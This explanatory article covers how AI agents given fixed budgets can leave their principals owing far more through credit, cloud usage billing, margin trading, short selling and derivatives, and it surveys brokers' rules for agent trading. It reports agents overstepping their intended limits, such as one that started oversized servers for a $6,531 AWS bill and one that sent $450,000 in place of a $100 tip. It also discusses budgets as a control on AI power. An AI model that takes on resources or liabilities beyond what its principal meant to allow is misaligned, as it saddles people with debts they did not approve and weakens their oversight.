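# How AI Agents Can Owe More Than Their Budgets: Leverage, Credit and Contractual Commitments

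## How an agent with a fixed balance can owe more than it holds

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as buying, trading or signing contracts, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents already hold cryptocurrency wallets, and several products let them buy things through ordinary bank accounts and payment networks (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*). One obvious safeguard, giving the agent only a fixed sum, limits how much cash it can pay out but does much less to limit its debt, because brokers, cloud companies and suppliers routinely let customers act now and pay later.

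Suppose a small company gives an agent $1,000 to run a research project. On its first day the agent does four things:

- It deposits $200 with a broker as security for a $2,000 position in bitcoin.
- It starts cloud servers that cost $5 an hour, which the provider will bill at the end of the month.
- It takes out a one-year data subscription at $50 a month and pays for the first month.
- It accepts a supplier's invoice for $700, due in 30 days.

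The balance is now $750, and no payment has come near the limit. A month later, the $700 invoice and the second subscription payment of $50 bring the balance to zero. The agent has spent exactly its budget, but the company still owes $500 on the subscription and $3,600 for a month of servers. The broker may also have a claim if bitcoin has fallen by more than 10%.

Sometimes an agent's balance doesn't limit even its cash spending. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reported that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, head of the billing firm Maxio, used up $1,000 of tokens (the units in which AI companies meter their models) in one weekend. According to Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, a company blog post about the incident, the agent's wallet charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. The sums were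 small and Jenkins was relaxed about them, but the $1,000 was only the size of each refill, not a limit on the total.

### The stages of a purchase

When someone buys a newspaper with coins, the decision, the debt and the payment all happen within a few seconds, so there is little reason to tell them apart. Credit pulls them apart, and an agent's purchase can then pass through five stages:

1. **Authorisation:** the principal permits the act, or some check finds that it falls within what the principal has permitted.
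2. **Commitment:** the agent does something that obliges the principal to pay later, whether or not any money moves now.
3. **Use:** the principal receives the goods, runs the service or holds the position.
4. **Invoice:** the creditor states the sum.
5. **Settlement:** the money moves.

Financial markets have long used a similar separation. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes how a quote becomes an order, then a trade, then a cleared obligation and finally a settlement. Gong defines software as a financial agent when it can "create or discharge obligations", regardless of how well it converses.

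The debt arises at different stages in the four cases. The subscription debt arises when the agent accepts a fixed twelve-month term. The company then owes $600 even if nobody opens the data, and the monthly instalments only spread out the payment. Similarly, the company is bound to pay the $700 invoice when the agent accepts the supplier's terms, assuming the supplier delivers, and the 30 days only postpone the payment.

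Starting the servers commits the company to an hourly price but not to a total. The debt grows with each hour of use. By the time the provider sends an invoice, the company already owes the full amount, and refusing to pay would not cancel the debt.

The bitcoin position differs from the others because opening it creates a contingent liability, a debt that arises only if some later event happens. In this case, the debt arises if the price falls far enough to exhaust the $200 deposit while the position is open. The broker deducts the losses from the company's account and asks for any shortfall, so it doesn't need to send an invoice.

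| What the agent did | Cash out on day one | When the debt arises | Most the company could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a $2,000 bitcoin position | $200 | During use, if losses exceed the deposit | $2,000 |
| Started servers at $5 an hour | $0 | During use, hour by hour | $3,600 if they stop after 30 days |
| Took a one-year subscription | $50 | At commitment | $600 |
| Accepted a $700 invoice | $0 | At commitment | $700 |

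It can be hard to tell when an agent has made a commitment. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) describe an airline whose agent must find hotel rooms for stranded passengers, bargaining with several hotels at once under a single budget. A late confirmation can leave the airline unsure whether it has already bought the rooms. A revised offer can make an earlier approval worthless, because somebody checked the old terms but the agent accepted the new ones. Eberhardt and Habiba conclude that the parties have to agree in advance when a confirmation creates an obligation, since a log of the conversation will not settle it.

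Authorisation has its own weakness because it usually checks only one transaction at a time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, calls it a "local validity filter". An agent can repeat or split its purchases so that each one passes the check while the series exceeds what the principal meant to allow. The $1,000 agent did not need to split its purchases, because each of its four acts would pass a check that only compared the payment due that day with the balance.

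### Adding up what the principal could owe

Cash outflow is the money that has left the account. Total exposure is the most the principal could lose or owe from everything the agent has done so far, including the money already spent. It has four parts:

**Total exposure = cash spent + fixed sums still owed + usage charges that can build up before the service stops + the worst loss on open positions and contingent terms**

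By the end of the first day, the company has spent $50 on the first month of data. It still owes $550 for the rest of the subscription and $700 for the invoice. Usage charges will come to $3,600 if someone switches the servers off after 30 days. The bitcoin position could lose at most $2,000, if the price fell to zero. These amounts total $6,900, though only $250 left the account that day.

The "cash spent" line excludes the $200 deposit because the $2,000 worst loss already includes it. The deposit is cash that has left the balance, but counting it in both places would overstate the exposure.

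*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a marketplace for agents, instead defines an agent's economic exposure as the sum of the penalties on its active contracts. This definition suits a market in which contracts are the only source of risk, but it would omit an hourly server bill.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, object to counting commitments at face value, because the loss left after the buyer recovers what it can differs greatly between a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract. They instead charge each act at an estimate of that remaining loss, set high enough that the actual loss should exceed it only one time in twenty. In their simulated purchases, where buyers recovered three quarters of the value on average, the charge was 52 cents per dollar. At that rate, the $700 invoice would count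 as $364.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's measure lets an agent do more useful work within the same budget, and extreme losses, such as bitcoin going to zero in a month, are unlikely. But the measure depends on an estimate, and they acknowledge that losses can exceed the charges when someone misdescribes a purchase or when one event affects many purchases at once. The worst-case sum is cruder, but it shows how much a principal could lose, which is probably the first thing someone with limited savings wants to know.

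### Why some of the terms have no limit

The first two terms in the sum, cash spent and fixed prices, are always finite, but the other two can be unbounded.

Usage charges are a rate multiplied by a time. The company will owe $3,600 if somebody stops the servers after 30 days. If nobody does, the bill reaches $7,200 after 60 days and keeps growing. The rate can rise too, because an agent that can start one server can usually start another. Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, writes that services that charge by usage each have a meter and "none of them has a ceiling unless you built one". Many customers have built only an alert, a message that spending has passed a threshold. Heaton points out that if the email arrives at midnight on a Saturday, charges continue until somebody reads it on Monday. A hard cap, at which the provider blocks further use, does limit the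 bill, apart from any charges added because of a delay in the meter. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced such a cap in September 2026, but by mid-October it had reached only a limited number of customers.

The most an open position can lose depends on the direction of the bet. The company bought $2,000 of bitcoin and can lose no more than $2,000, because the price cannot go below zero. If the agent had bet on a fall instead, the loss would grow as the price rose, and it would have no limit because the price has no maximum.

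Contracts can contain the same kind of open-ended promise. An agent might accept terms that require its principal to compensate the other side for any losses a breach causes. Such a clause costs nothing when the agent accepts it and may never cost anything, but the amount the principal could owe has no limit unless the contract sets one.

A principal's total exposure may have no fixed limit unless someone sets one, either by negotiating a maximum into the contract or by installing a control that stops the service or closes the position. Such a control works only if it acts in time, and a broker that promises to close a losing position can do so only at a price somebody will accept.

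### Who owes the money

The agent normally owes nothing, because it is not a legal person and has no assets. "Its" $1,000 belongs to the company. Gong describes two layers, in which software may carry out the action but the same person or firm as before remains legally responsible for it. The grounds on which a court would hold the principal to a particular bargain vary, but in any case the creditor will seek payment from the principal.

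How much a creditor can collect depends on recourse, the right to collect from the principal's other assets. If the broker had agreed to take no more than the deposit, the company's worst loss on bitcoin would be $200 rather than $2,000. With full recourse, the broker can pursue the company for the remaining $1,800. The $1,000 budget is no defence because the broker never agreed to it and probably didn't know about it.

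In May 2026 an agent with access to an AWS account set out to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent started five oversized servers and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The person running the agent asked the community for donations to cover the bill. AWS later reduced it to $1,894, but a principal cannot count on a creditor making such a concession.

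An agent using a wallet with no credit behind it cannot spend more than the wallet holds. Marino and Juels recount how an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 worth of a cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. The loss was far larger than the DN42 bill, and blockchain transfers generally cannot be reversed, but it left no debt. The DN42 agent had no such balance to spend, only an account that its operator would have to pay for later.

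For organisations, the consequences go beyond the money owed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that if a company cannot say who is legally responsible for its agents' actions, its directors may be unable to show that they took proper care in approving the agents.

### Budgets as a limit on power

The question also bears on the wider debate about how to control AI systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They expect capabilities to keep growing, but argue that capability leads to loss of control only through power, so people can intervene either before a system gains power or after. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently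 capable system, so they work on aligning the goals of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think power can be withheld and would concentrate on doing so.

Money is a clear example of power in this sense because, as Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, it serves so many different goals. Marino and Juels would treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in its own right, since an agent that can acquire it can use it to acquire computing power and other resources.

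A budget is one of the simpler ways to withhold power from an agent. It follows the security principle of least privilege, which Narayanan and Kapoor endorse: a system gets only the resources its task requires. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends the same for permissions. A budget is also external to the model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI should be external so that a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They list financial controls among the existing institutional safeguards that would protect against a misaligned system.

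All of this assumes that the financial control covers everything the agent can command. With credit, that assumption fails even if the agent does nothing clever. With $250 of cash, the agent in the example controlled a $2,000 position, a set of servers, a year of data and $700 worth of a supplier's work. If its power is its ability to change things in the world, the company gave it several times the power you would expect from the $1,000 figure.

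A budget limits that power only if it covers debts as well as payments. A rule that no more than $1,000 may leave the account would allow all four of the agent's acts, but a rule that total exposure may not exceed $1,000 would block the first, because the bitcoin position alone could cost the company $2,000.

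## Margin, short selling and derivatives

The company's agent deposited $200 as margin for its $2,000 bitcoin position. Margin is money that a trader puts up as security for a position larger than the deposit. The position was worth ten times the margin, so its leverage was 10. When a trader buys shares on margin, the broker lends the rest of the price. With a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, nobody lends anything at the start. Instead, the trader promises to pay any losses, and the broker or exchange makes sure the other side gets its money if the trader doesn't pay.

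Leverage much higher than 10 times is easy to find. Better Markets (2026), a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, sets no limit on leverage and lets each exchange choose its own. Traders outside the US can get up to 500 times leverage, so a 0.2% price move against them wipes out their deposit. Better Markets also cites a study of the crypto exchange Binance in which almost 80% of customers traded at 20 times leverage.

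### From deposit to forced sale

If the price moves the wrong way, a leveraged position goes through these steps:

1. The trader posts the initial margin, the deposit that the broker demands before it opens the position.
2. The broker keeps revaluing the position at the market price, adding gains to the account and subtracting losses. The deposit plus gains and minus losses is the trader's equity.
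3. If the equity falls below the maintenance margin, the minimum for keeping the position open, the broker can make a margin call, a demand for more money.
4. If the money doesn't arrive in time, the broker closes the position at whatever price the market offers. This is forced liquidation.
5. The broker returns any equity that is left. If the losses came to more than the equity, the account has a deficit.

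A margin call can leave the principal very little time to pay. The broker Plus500's US futures agreement (2026) defines a reasonable time as one hour, or less if market conditions warrant it. Yet Coinbase's *What is a liquidation buffer?* warns futures customers that a bank transfer can take three to five business days. Crypto exchanges generally don't make margin calls. According to Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, the exchange starts closing a trader's losing positions as soon as the trader's equity drops below the maintenance margin.

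An agent that can move money might meet a margin call itself by adding funds to the account. This may save the position, but it also exposes more of the principal's money to a losing trade. A control that monitors purchases might not count the transfer as spending, because the money only moves between two of the principal's own accounts.

### The price at which liquidation starts

Suppose a trader buys q units of something at price P0 with leverage L. The position is worth qP0, so the initial margin is qP0/L. If the price falls to P, the trader has lost q(P0 − P), and the remaining equity is:

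qP0/L − q(P0 − P)

The maintenance margin is a fraction m of the position's current value, or mqP. Liquidation starts when the equity has fallen to that amount. Setting the two equal and dividing by q gives:

P0/L − P0 + P = mP

Solving for P gives the liquidation price:

**P = P0(1 − 1/L)/(1 − m)**

This formula applies to a long position, which gains when the price rises. For a short position, which gains when the price falls, both minus signs become plus signs. Hyperliquid's formula reduces to the same expression when a position has its own margin, although fees and other small payments can change the result slightly.

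At 20 times leverage, a $1,000 deposit controls $20,000 of an asset. Hyperliquid sets the maintenance margin at half the initial margin required at an asset's maximum leverage, so m is 2.5% if that maximum is 20 times. The liquidation price is then 0.95/0.975, or 97.4% of the entry price, so liquidation starts after a fall of about 2.6%. At that point the trader has lost $513 and has $487 left. The deposit runs out after a fall of 5%, at a price that exchanges such as BitMEX call the bankruptcy price.

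The exchange therefore has to sell while the price is between 2.6% and 5% below the entry price. If the price drops 10% before anyone can sell, the position loses $2,000. That uses up the $1,000 deposit and leaves a $1,000 deficit, which the principal owes if the broker has recourse. More generally, with a deposit D and leverage L, a sudden price drop of a fraction g leaves a deficit of D(Lg − 1) whenever Lg is greater than 1.

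The table applies these formulas to a $1,000 deposit with a maintenance rate of 2.5%.

| Leverage | Size of position | Fall that starts liquidation | Fall that exhausts the deposit | Debt after a sudden 10% fall | Debt after a sudden 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,000 | 48.7% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | $5,000 | 17.9% | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| 10 | $10,000 | 7.7% | 10% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $20,000 | 2.6% | 5% | $1,000 | $3,000 |

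A higher maintenance rate makes a debt less likely, because the broker starts selling earlier. Kalshi, a US exchange, gives the example of a $1,000 deposit that controls $5,000 of bitcoin with a maintenance rate of about 13%. By the formula, liquidation would start after a fall of about 8%, and the price would have to fall about another 12 percentage points to use up the deposit. At a rate of 2.5%, that gap would be only about two points. However, a higher rate also means that the trader can lose the position in a price swing it would have survived at a lower rate.

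### Why liquidation can come too late

Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, describes two ways in which a liquidation can fail. The price can jump past the liquidation level before the exchange manages to trade, or buyers can disappear, so that even a modest fall leaves nobody to sell to at a reasonable price. In either case, the size of the deficit depends on the price at which the sale actually happens. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) defines it, for a long position, as:

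**Deficit = quantity × (bankruptcy price − sale price), or zero if the sale price is higher**

If the asset in the earlier example cost $100, the trader held 200 units with a bankruptcy price of $95. Selling them at $90 produces the $1,000 deficit.

Selling a large position also pushes the price down further. Hyperliquid tries to limit this by initially sending only a fifth of any position above $100,000 to the market. But smaller positions can also go straight from healthy to insolvent. The crypto exchange dYdX warns that this can happen in a single price update.

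An agent can place a stop-loss, an order to sell once the price reaches a chosen level. Like forced liquidation, an ordinary stop-loss sells at the next available price, which may be worse than the chosen one. Some brokers offer a guaranteed stop, which commits the broker to the chosen price. ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, notes that a guaranteed stop remains useful when the market jumps and an ordinary close-out would go through at a worse price.

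### The worst loss on each instrument

So far the trader has bought something and suffered when its price fell. Other positions have quite different worst cases.

Short selling means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later to return to the lender. The seller profits if the price falls, but has to buy the shares back at whatever they then cost. An option gives its buyer the right to trade at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. A call is a right to buy and a put a right to sell. The buyer pays a premium, which the seller keeps, but the seller has to trade if the buyer exercises the option.

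A future is an agreement to trade at a set price on a future date, or to pay the difference in cash. A perpetual future has no end date, and its holders pay each other small sums at regular intervals to keep its price close to the asset's. A contract for difference (CFD) is a cash bet on a price, usually against the broker.

The options in the table each cover 100 shares.

| What the agent does | Cash on the first day | Most the principal can lose |
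|---|---|---|
| Buys a call for $200 | Pays $200 | $200 |
| Sells a put with a $50 strike for $200 and sets aside $5,000 to honour it (a cash-secured put) | Receives $200 | $4,800, if the share becomes worthless |
| Sells 100 shares short at $50 | Receives $5,000, which the broker holds as security | No limit |
| Sells a call with a $50 strike for $200 without owning the shares (an uncovered call) | Receives $200 | No limit |
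| Buys a future | Deposits margin | The full value of the contract, or more if the price goes below zero |
| Sells a future | Deposits margin | No limit |
| Trades a perpetual future | Deposits margin | As for a future, unless the exchange absorbs losses beyond the margin |
| Trades a CFD | Deposits margin | As for a future, but for European retail clients no more than the money in the account |

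Of these, the uncovered call is the hardest to control with a spending limit. Suppose the agent sells one for $200, giving the buyer the right to purchase 100 shares at $50 each, and the share price rises from $50 to $120. When the buyer exercises that right, the agent must buy the shares for $12,000 and sell them to the buyer for $5,000. The principal loses $7,000 on the shares, or $6,800 after counting the $200 premium. At $250 a share, the net loss would be $19,800.

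On the day of the sale, however, a control that tracks only cash flow would record $200 of income, and the agent's balance would rise from $1,000 to $1,200. If the agent can spend its whole balance, taking on an unlimited liability has increased its budget. The broker will demand margin, which is security for the loss but doesn't limit it.

This kind of control can even discourage the safer trade. The agent could cap its loss by also buying a call with a $60 strike, because any rise above $60 would then earn back on the second option what it loses on the first. If the second call costs $50, the worst loss is $850, which is the $1,000 gap between the two strikes minus the $150 of premium the agent keeps. But an outflow rule would deduct the $50 from the agent's budget, and would deduct nothing if the agent left the risk uncovered.

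### Oil below zero

On April 20, 2020, the price of US crude oil for delivery in May fell by $55.90 to settle at −$37.63 a barrel (Skinner, 2020, *As US Oil Prices Turn Negative, How Did Brokers Respond?*). Storage was scarce, so holders of the contract were paying others to take the oil. Because the price could fall below zero, a buyer could lose more than the full purchase price.

Customers of Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, held contracts that paid out in cash based on that price. The next day, Interactive Brokers (2020) announced that several of them had lost more than the equity in their accounts. *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order from the regulator, the CFTC, explains how the broker's safeguards failed.

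Interactive Brokers' software treated negative prices as errors. Customers' screens did not show them properly, and customers could not enter sell orders once the price was below zero. The system that valued their accounts did not receive the negative prices either, so it overstated the accounts' value and never tried to liquidate them. The exchange operator had been issuing notices about possible negative prices since April 3, and Interactive Brokers had begun testing the necessary changes but had not finished. An AI agent trading through the broker that afternoon would also have been unable to enter sell orders below zero, however closely it watched the market.

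A second flaw let customers take on too much risk to begin with. Interactive Brokers normally required $8,462.50 of initial margin for one of the contracts, but its system never required more than the contract's market value. The margin therefore fell with the oil price, and customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the normal rule allowed. At $2.50 a barrel, for example, a contract for 1,000 barrels required only $2,500 of margin. Its buyer would have lost $40,130 by settlement, or 16 times that margin.

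The broker says it compensated 272 customers for losses totaling more than $82.57 million, about $300,000 each on average, partly by forgiving what they owed. It made the offer only to customers who had logged in while prices were negative, and covered only the part of their losses caused by the price falling below zero. The CFTC also fined Interactive Brokers $1.75 million for failing to supervise its systems. The broker neither admitted nor denied the findings.

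This was an extreme day made worse by faulty software, so it is weak evidence of how often liquidation fails. But fixing the margin flaw alone would not have limited losses to the deposit. Someone who bought at $2.50 and posted the full $8,462.50 would still have ended the day owing more than $31,000, unless a working liquidation system had sold the contract as the price fell.

### Who pays when the deposit runs out

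In the United States, futures customers normally have to pay any losses beyond their deposits. Before opening an account, a broker must give the customer a risk statement, which eCFR's *Public disclosures by futures commission merchants* sets out word for word. It warns that customers can lose more than they deposit, "will be liable for any resulting deficit", and may find it impossible to close a position in some markets. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also forbids futures brokers to say that they will limit a customer's loss, so Interactive Brokers could not have promised in advance to forgive its customers' debts, although it could forgive them afterwards.

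European rules for CFDs go the other way. In 2018, ESMA (2018) introduced three limits for retail clients, which national regulators later made permanent:

- Leverage on cryptocurrencies could be no more than 2, and on individual shares no more than 5.
- Brokers had to start closing positions once an account's equity fell to half of the required initial margin.
- A client could not lose more than the money in the account, a guarantee known as negative balance protection.

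With $1,000 of margin on a $2,000 bitcoin CFD, the broker would close the position after the price fell about 25%. The negative balance guarantee matters only if the price then jumps past the point where the deposit runs out, in which case the broker bears the remaining loss. Finance Magnates' *How Some Traders Are Exploiting Negative Balance Protection* describes this as moving the burden of extreme market events from retail clients to brokerage firms.

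Because the guarantee applies to the whole account, a single trade may lose much more than its margin. If a principal keeps $10,000 in a CFD account and the agent uses $1,000 of it as margin, a large enough price jump against the position could take all $10,000. A principal who wants to risk only $1,000 can limit the loss to that amount by keeping only $1,000 in the account.

The guarantee also depends on the type of contract. ESMA's definition of a CFD excludes ordinary futures and options, and eToro (2025) tells its European and British clients that they can lose more than their deposit on futures. An agent could therefore lose its principal's protection by switching products at the same broker. Relabelling a product should not remove the protection, however. ESMA's *On identifying derivatives within the scope of the national product intervention measures* (2026) warns firms that many products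 sold as perpetual futures probably count as CFDs, whatever their name.

Crypto exchanges have developed their own system, partly because many of them do not know who their traders are and so cannot pursue them for debts. The trader's margin covers losses first, and it can be isolated or cross. Under isolated margin, each position has its own deposit, and liquidating the position does not affect the rest of the account. Under cross margin, all the money in the account supports all the positions, so one bad trade can empty the account.

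On Hyperliquid, if ordinary selling fails and equity drops below two thirds of the maintenance margin, a fund called the liquidator vault takes over the position and its remaining margin. In the 20-times example, the trader would lose up to about $325 this way, on top of the market losses. The vault keeps the money as a buffer against its own losses.

Many exchanges also have an insurance fund, which pays the difference when a position sells for less than its bankruptcy price. Binance's *Introduction to Futures Insurance Funds* says the fund does not refund traders' own losses. BitMEX does not demand payment from traders whose balances have gone negative, so they lose no more than their margin.

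If the fund runs out, many exchanges turn to automatic deleveraging, which comes at the expense of profitable traders. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* explains that the exchange ranks traders on the opposite side of the failed position by their profit and leverage, then closes their positions at the previous price. These traders keep the profit they have made up to that price but lose any later gains.

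The largest use of this mechanism came on October 10 and 11, 2025, when several exchanges exhausted their insurance funds in a crash. Chitra's study of Hyperliquid covers a 12-minute period when $2.1 billion of positions closed. He estimates that the losing accounts had a combined deficit of about $100 million, and that Hyperliquid took between $45 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover that deficit.

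Automatic deleveraging can raise an agent's exposure without the agent doing anything. Suppose an agent owns bitcoin and holds a short perpetual future to protect against a fall in the price. In a crash, the short position makes a large profit, which puts it near the front of the queue for deleveraging. If the exchange closes the short, the agent still owns the bitcoin but is no longer protected, and the price may still be falling.

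The position is less clear for the perpetual futures that US exchanges now offer. The CFTC approved the first of these, Kalshi's bitcoin contract, on May 29, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026). Kalshi's *How Margin Works* describes its margin as isolated but says that losses can exceed it in extreme conditions. Kalshi's *Understanding Liquidation* adds that the clearinghouse, the body that guarantees the trades, absorbs any deficit and that a customer's other margin is unaffected. Absorbing a deficit so that the winners get paid does not rule out collecting it from the loser later, so the customer's loss may not be limited to the deposit. The CFTC treats these contracts as futures, so the ban on promising to limit losses presumably covers the brokers that handle them.

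Keeping money in a separate account does not always protect it. Coinbase tells its US futures customers that, if their funds cannot cover a deficit, it may sell the cryptocurrency in their ordinary trading account. A principal who gives an agent access only to the futures account could therefore still lose coins held in the trading account.

### US share trading after June 2026

Buying shares on margin is less risky. The US rule Regulation T generally lets customers borrow up to half the price of a share, and the minimum maintenance margin is 25%. Under the formula, liquidation then occurs when the price falls by one third, and the customer owes money only if the price falls by more than half before the broker can sell.

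Until recently, another rule kept small accounts from trading this way many times a day. Schwab's *SEC Approves Scrapping $25,000 Day Trader Minimum* (2026) explains that anyone who made four or more day trades (buying and selling the same security on the same day) within five business days became a "pattern day trader" and had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. The rule would have stopped an agent with $1,000 almost at once.

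FINRA (2026), the body that oversees US brokers, abolished the day-trade count and the minimum from June 4, 2026, though brokers have until October 20, 2027 to make the change. Schwab planned to stop counting day trades on June 8. The borrowing limit and the ordinary maintenance margin are unchanged.

In place of the old rule, brokers must calculate each account's intraday margin deficit, broadly the largest shortfall between its equity and the required margin after any trade that day that added risk. A broker can check this continuously and block any trade that would cause a shortfall, or calculate it once for the day. With a single calculation, the broker may not discover until the market closes that an account could not support its trades. This matters more for software than for people, because an agent can make hundreds of trades by then.

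The penalties are also slow compared with the speed of an agent. The broker must require the customer to make up a shortfall "as promptly as possible", but it must freeze new borrowing and short selling only if the customer makes a practice of paying late and has still not paid after five business days. The freeze lasts up to 90 days. Shortfalls of no more than $1,000 or 5% of the account's equity, whichever is smaller, do not count towards such a practice. For a principal with a small account, protection during the trading day now depends largely on whether the broker has chosen to check in real time.

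## What AI trading agents have done with leverage and what brokers allow

Language models were trading real money with leverage before any US broker had built its own connection for them. From October to November 2025, the AI company Nof1 ran the first season of Alpha Arena, in which six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid without human intervention. Two made money, and the other four lost between 31% and 63%.

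| Model | Final balance (rounded) | Return | Price move that would give this return at 10 times leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,230 | +22% | 2.2% in its favour |
| DeepSeek | $10,490 | +5% | 0.5% in its favour |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,920 | −31% | 3.1% against it |
| Grok 4 | $5,470 | −45% | 4.5% against it |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,330 | −57% | 5.7% against it |
| GPT-5 | $3,730 | −63% | 6.3% against it |

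Together the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $43,200, a loss of 28%. The last column is only an illustration, because the final balances do not show how much leverage each model used. It assumes that each model put its whole account behind a single position and paid no fees. If so, a difference of about 8.5 percentage points in price moves would explain the gap between the best and worst accounts.

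A gap that small could easily be luck. Suppose a coin's price moves at random by about 2% on a typical day. Over 16 days the typical move is about 8%, because ups and downs partly cancel and the total grows only with the square root of time. At 3 times leverage, luck alone would typically shift an account by 24%, which is more than Qwen gained. If one model really were better than another by 10 percentage points a season, it would take about 46 seasons to show it with reasonable confidence. (The uncertainty in the difference between two averages over n seasons is 24 × √(2/n) points, which falls to 5 points when n is about 46.)

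The season also covered only one period in one market. A model that tends to bet on falling prices will do well when prices fall, even if it can't predict them.

In a 2026 trial, the University of Hong Kong's business school gave each agent $100,000 and the same leverage settings, which made the agents easier to compare. Two agents with the same settings can still take very different risks if one commits a tenth of its money and the other commits all of it.

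Whether an agent's bad trades can leave its principal in debt depends mainly on the rules of the place where it trades. No account in Alpha Arena finished below zero. The models traded on Hyperliquid, where losses beyond a trader's margin fall on the exchange's vault and on other traders, so each model could lose at most its $10,000. With the same trades at a US futures broker, a sudden price jump could have left Nof1 in debt.

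### How agents reach a brokerage account

Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, tested 14 US brokers and found that seven run their own servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use outside services. All seven servers launched in 2026. Through these servers, an agent can read a customer's positions and draft or place orders. Inskip included only connections that don't let the agent withdraw money, although she notes that the broker Public says its automated strategies can transfer money.

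Robinhood (2026) announced on September 29 that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times per account. Most of these uses presumably just fetch data. By mid-November, Finder reported about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion of trades, or about $8,000 per account.

Brokers differ most in whether an agent can submit an order or only draft one. The standard connection at Interactive Brokers only allows drafts. Inskip used it to ask Claude for a trade on USO, an oil fund priced at $127.66 that she expected to reach $140 within two weeks. Claude proposed buying a call with a $130 strike and selling one with a $140 strike, at a net cost of up to $2.80 a share. The trade could lose at most $280 per contract, because the $130 call covers the $140 call.

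Claude chose the later of two expiry dates partly because it mistakenly thought the extra week cost nothing. If the fund reached $140 the day before the earlier date, the later-dated position would be worth about $6.30 a share, compared with $8.30 for the earlier-dated one. The draft order appeared in a separate tab, where Inskip could reject or edit it. She describes this as a chance to catch a bad order, with no guarantee that anyone will. The error would have reduced the profit without raising the maximum loss, so a control that tracked only exposure would have missed it.

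### The rules at each broker

On October 21, 2026, Interactive Brokers added a second option, Autonomous Trading, which lets an agent submit orders itself. The agent can trade only inside an AI Partition, a walled-off part of the customer's account. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* sets out its main limits:

- The customer funds the partition by moving cash into it, up to a maximum, and cannot move existing positions there.
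- The agent can trade eligible shares and options on shares.
- It cannot borrow, sell short, or buy penny stocks or fractions of a share.

According to Inskip, customers must also qualify by holding an individual account without margin and approving at least ten AI-drafted trades of $100 or more over two weeks. Interactive Brokers plans to offer the feature to clients of its US, Australian, Irish and Singaporean companies. It is not open to new sign-ups from British clients.

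The table compares the brokers as of early November 2026, based mostly on Inskip's tests. A dash means she reports no special rule for agents, so the account's ordinary permissions probably apply. Event contracts are bets on whether something will happen.

| Broker and connection | Separate account | Margin | Short selling | Derivatives | Order caps | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
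| Interactive Brokers, standard | No | – | – | Options | None listed | Every order |
| Interactive Brokers, AI Partition | Yes, funded with cash | No | No | Options on shares | None listed, but a limit on funding | Not after the first ten trades |
| Robinhood | Yes | Unclear | Not of shares | Single options | None | Optional, and off by default for outside agents |
| Webull, hosted server | No | – | – | Options, futures, event contracts | Customer can set them | Every order |
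| Webull, local server | No | – | – | Options, futures, event contracts | $10,000 and 1,000 shares by default | No |
| tastytrade | – | – | – | Options | $50,000 of buying power by default | No |
| Public | Optional | – | – | Options, event contracts | None | Once per automated strategy |
| Moomoo | No | – | – | – | – | Optional |
| TradeStation | – | As the account allows | As the account allows | Options, futures | None published | Every order |
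| eToro, outside the US | Agent Portfolios | – | – | – | – | – |

Webull's two rows differ because one covers a hosted server, which runs on Webull's computers, and the other covers a local server, which runs on the customer's. Since September 29, the hosted server has held each order until the customer confirms it in Webull. The local server places orders directly in the customer's main account, within the caps. It starts in a practice environment, whereas tastytrade's server connects to live trading unless the customer configures it otherwise.

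Public goes furthest in removing people from individual trades. A customer describes a strategy and approves it once, and the agent carries it out repeatedly. Public tells customers that it will not alert them before a trade or wait for their confirmation, and that they cannot reverse a completed trade. Public has offered dedicated accounts for agents since October but does not require them.

eToro, which sells CFDs, lets agents place orders inside Agent Portfolios with a minimum of $200. It does not offer them to US clients. European retail clients have the negative balance guarantee, but if an Agent Portfolio counts as part of a larger account, a leveraged CFD could in principle lose more than the $200 in the portfolio.

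### Whether Robinhood's agents can sell options or borrow

Robinhood confines an agent's trades to a separate account, and Inskip writes that the money in that account caps the damage. This is true if the agent only buys things and pays for them in full. It may be false if the agent can borrow or sell options, and Robinhood has changed what agents can trade several times since it launched the product:

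- On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) opened the accounts to agents for share trading only, and promised options, crypto and futures later.
- In mid-June, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* still restricted agents to "long equities orders only", which rules out selling shares short.
- By July 28, according to The Information, Robinhood had added options.
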